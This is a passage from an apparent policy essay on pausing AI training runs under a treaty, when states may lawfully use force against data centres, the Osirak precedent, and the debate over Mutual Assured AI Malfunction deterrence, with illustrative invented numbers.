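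The effect is small mainly because Anthropic is continuing its other research. The company is also experimenting with a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland reports that following this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested for legislation, would postpone it by about two months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, but in the forecasts the 14-day wait postpones full automation several times as long as a six-week delay to one training run does.

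A pause imposed on a suspected state is meant to stop the disputed training run from advancing while inspectors work, rather than to slow AI progress in general. If the chips are off for 14 days, a run that would have taken 104 days takes at least 118, unless the state has moved the unfinished model to other chips. The order should therefore forbid copying the model off the site, although inspectors would find this hard to enforce. The state's researchers could still work on better methods. If the computation needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, two weeks of progress would reduce it by about 4%, so the state would still lose most of the 14 days.

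Anthropic chose its delay and can end it at any time, while its competitors carry on. A treaty pause would need inspectors to confirm it and a rule on who can lift it. Even a pause by countries might not last if others stayed out. Scher and colleagues think that if only the US and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A voluntary pause can still help negotiations. Lifland proposes that the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal. If China raced ahead anyway, the US would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

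### When may a state use force?

If a suspected state refuses to pause its project, another state may consider stepping in to stop it. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows this as a Protective Action, which could mean hacking into a data centre, seizing its chips or bombing it. The target can be a party to the agreement or a state outside it. The acting state needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to, and its action must be necessary and proportionate.

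Under the draft, Protective Actions are a last resort. Other measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, must come first "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". But because 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's training ceiling in 28 hours, a government could call almost any forbidden run time-sensitive and skip those measures.

The draft's definitions also make force easier to justify, because any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to have the aim of creating superintelligence. Secretly training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which exceeded the ceiling in 2024, would therefore count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The acting state would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but it would not have to prove what the developer was trying to build, which is the hardest factual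 question.

Some of Article XII's safeguards are sensible. The acting state must publish a statement giving the action's purpose, its targets and what would make the state stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep that promise.

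Similar agreements often leave all this unsaid. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think a clear threat deters violations better, and because written conditions may prevent misuse.

### Is a training run an armed attack?

A treaty cannot make an attack lawful just by permitting it, because the UN Charter bans the use of force between states and prevails over other treaties. The parties to an AI agreement might argue that they had consented to Protective Actions in advance, though lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go. That argument would not apply to a state outside the agreement, which has not consented.

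The two established exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and scholars take these words literally, which would rule out a strike on an unfinished model. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

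Some governments have since argued for a looser idea of imminence. In 2002 the US said it had to take account of what modern enemies could do with little warning. In 2017 Britain's attorney general said the relevant factors included the likelihood and scale of an attack and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. Supporters of a strike on a data centre would rely on that last factor, because the final days of a training run might be the last chance to stop the model from being copied.

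Even the looser test concerns an expected attack. A government that trains a model to attack its neighbours might meet that test, but one that carelessly trains a model it can't control has not planned to attack anyone. Article XII invokes self-defence in both situations, which goes well beyond most readings of the Charter.

Self-defence must also be necessary. If the suspected state has turned off its chips and admitted inspectors, it is very hard to argue that another state had to bomb the chips. A state that fears a strike therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to accept a pause.

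### The strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons and that bombing it after it had started would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel.

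The notes to the MIRI draft cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for Protective Actions, but they omit Osirak. The cited cases show that states use force against weapons programmes, but they don't establish that doing so was lawful. The Council's reaction is hard to predict, since it did not condemn Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor in 2007.

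Analysts still disagree about whether the Osirak strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it turned an unfocused programme into a determined, secret one. Inspectors discovered the full scale of Iraq's uranium enrichment work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The strike's defenders reply that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can test what would have happened without the strike. But Iraq's switch to hidden sites is worrying because a strike on an AI facility could have the same effect, and a small cluster of chips is probably easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

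### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects with or without a treaty. Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, so they would attack its data centres or power supplies before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

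MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) against seven conditions for deterrence. Three of them are a red line that rivals can monitor, a believable threat, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from crossing the line. The essay expresses doubt that MAIM meets any of these three.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He expects this research to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. MIRI objects that the research might move too fast for that, and that the red line is set at about the latest possible moment to react. AI already does part of the research, and its share could grow gradually without giving rivals an obvious moment to act. Rivals would need inspections to know whether the line had been crossed, but the proposal relies on threats of sabotage to obtain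 those inspections.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from the last good copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the essay writer's experience of simulated crises, cyberattacks and even physical strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it, though the writer admits that the sample is small. The threat of a delay may not deter a state that expects its model to bring it world dominance, so its rivals would have to threaten something much worse.

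Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since the US and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated research could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Critics also doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect national security officials to understand the stakes, and add that even a country's allies would fear losing control of such a system.

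The reply about automated research may undermine the case for deterrence. Deterrence needs the research to be slow enough for rivals to detect and disrupt, but the argument for a decisive lead is strongest if the research is very fast. Some speed may satisfy both conditions, but nobody knows whether AI research would proceed at that speed.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that deterrence raises the risk of military escalation, but points out that a race does too. Deterrence could buy time for safety research, but it probably wouldn't last, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier. It would work only if governments believed that their rivals might attack.

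MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals could monitor more easily. The MIRI draft, published seven months later, limits both. The earlier line would delay some useful AI, but it would give a government more time to ask questions before it had to consider an attack.

### How the fear of a strike can backfire

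A government that expects an attack might give up its project, but it could also try to finish sooner or hide the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals' daily chance of successfully attacking a cluster is 2% if it is visible and 0.2% if it is hidden. The table shows the chance of finishing the training run described earlier.

| Cluster | Length of the run | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
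| 10,000 H100s, visible | 104 days | 12% |
| 100,000 H100s, visible | 10 days | 82% |
| 10,000 H100s, hidden | 104 days | 81% |

In practice, rivals would probably watch the larger cluster more closely and might attack before the run began. But the example shows why a threat that deters one government could persuade another to buy more chips or move them underground. A government with nothing to hide might also spread its chips across several sites to protect them, which would look like an attempt to avoid inspection.

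A government considering a strike also has reason to hurry, because a strike achieves much less once the violator has copied the finished model. Both governments could then act on weak evidence because each expects the other to move first.

### Would states wait for a ruling?

The MIRI draft aims for fast rulings, but Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can force a state to wait for one before attacking if it thinks its security is at stake. Whether waiting makes sense depends on the evidence and on how much the suspected state can do in the meantime.

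Suppose a strike causes 30 units of harm, including the risk of war, and a finished forbidden model causes 100. Assume that a strike would work, and that the worried state would attack after the ruling if the other state was guilty. Waiting avoids an attack on an innocent state, but a guilty one may finish its model before the ruling.

If the chance of a violation is 32%, waiting for the ruling is better unless the run has more than about a 64% chance of finishing first. If a positive inspection has raised the chance of a violation to 88%, that threshold falls to about 4%. A promise to rule within a few days might therefore restrain a government with a vague suspicion, but it would do little to restrain one with strong evidence if the run was still going.

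If the chips in the disputed cluster are turned off and inspectors can confirm it, the training run has almost no chance of finishing before the procedure does, so even a government with strong evidence can wait. This is harder with a hidden site, because inspectors must find it and get inside before anyone can confirm that it is off.

A pause also changes who benefits from delay. The suspected state would want a quick ruling so that it could restart its chips, while its accusers might prefer to take their time. The treaty could end the pause after 14 days unless the council had found a violation or inspectors had certified that the state was refusing access. But if the suspected state could vote on its own case, it could block the finding, wait out the 14 days, and restart the run.
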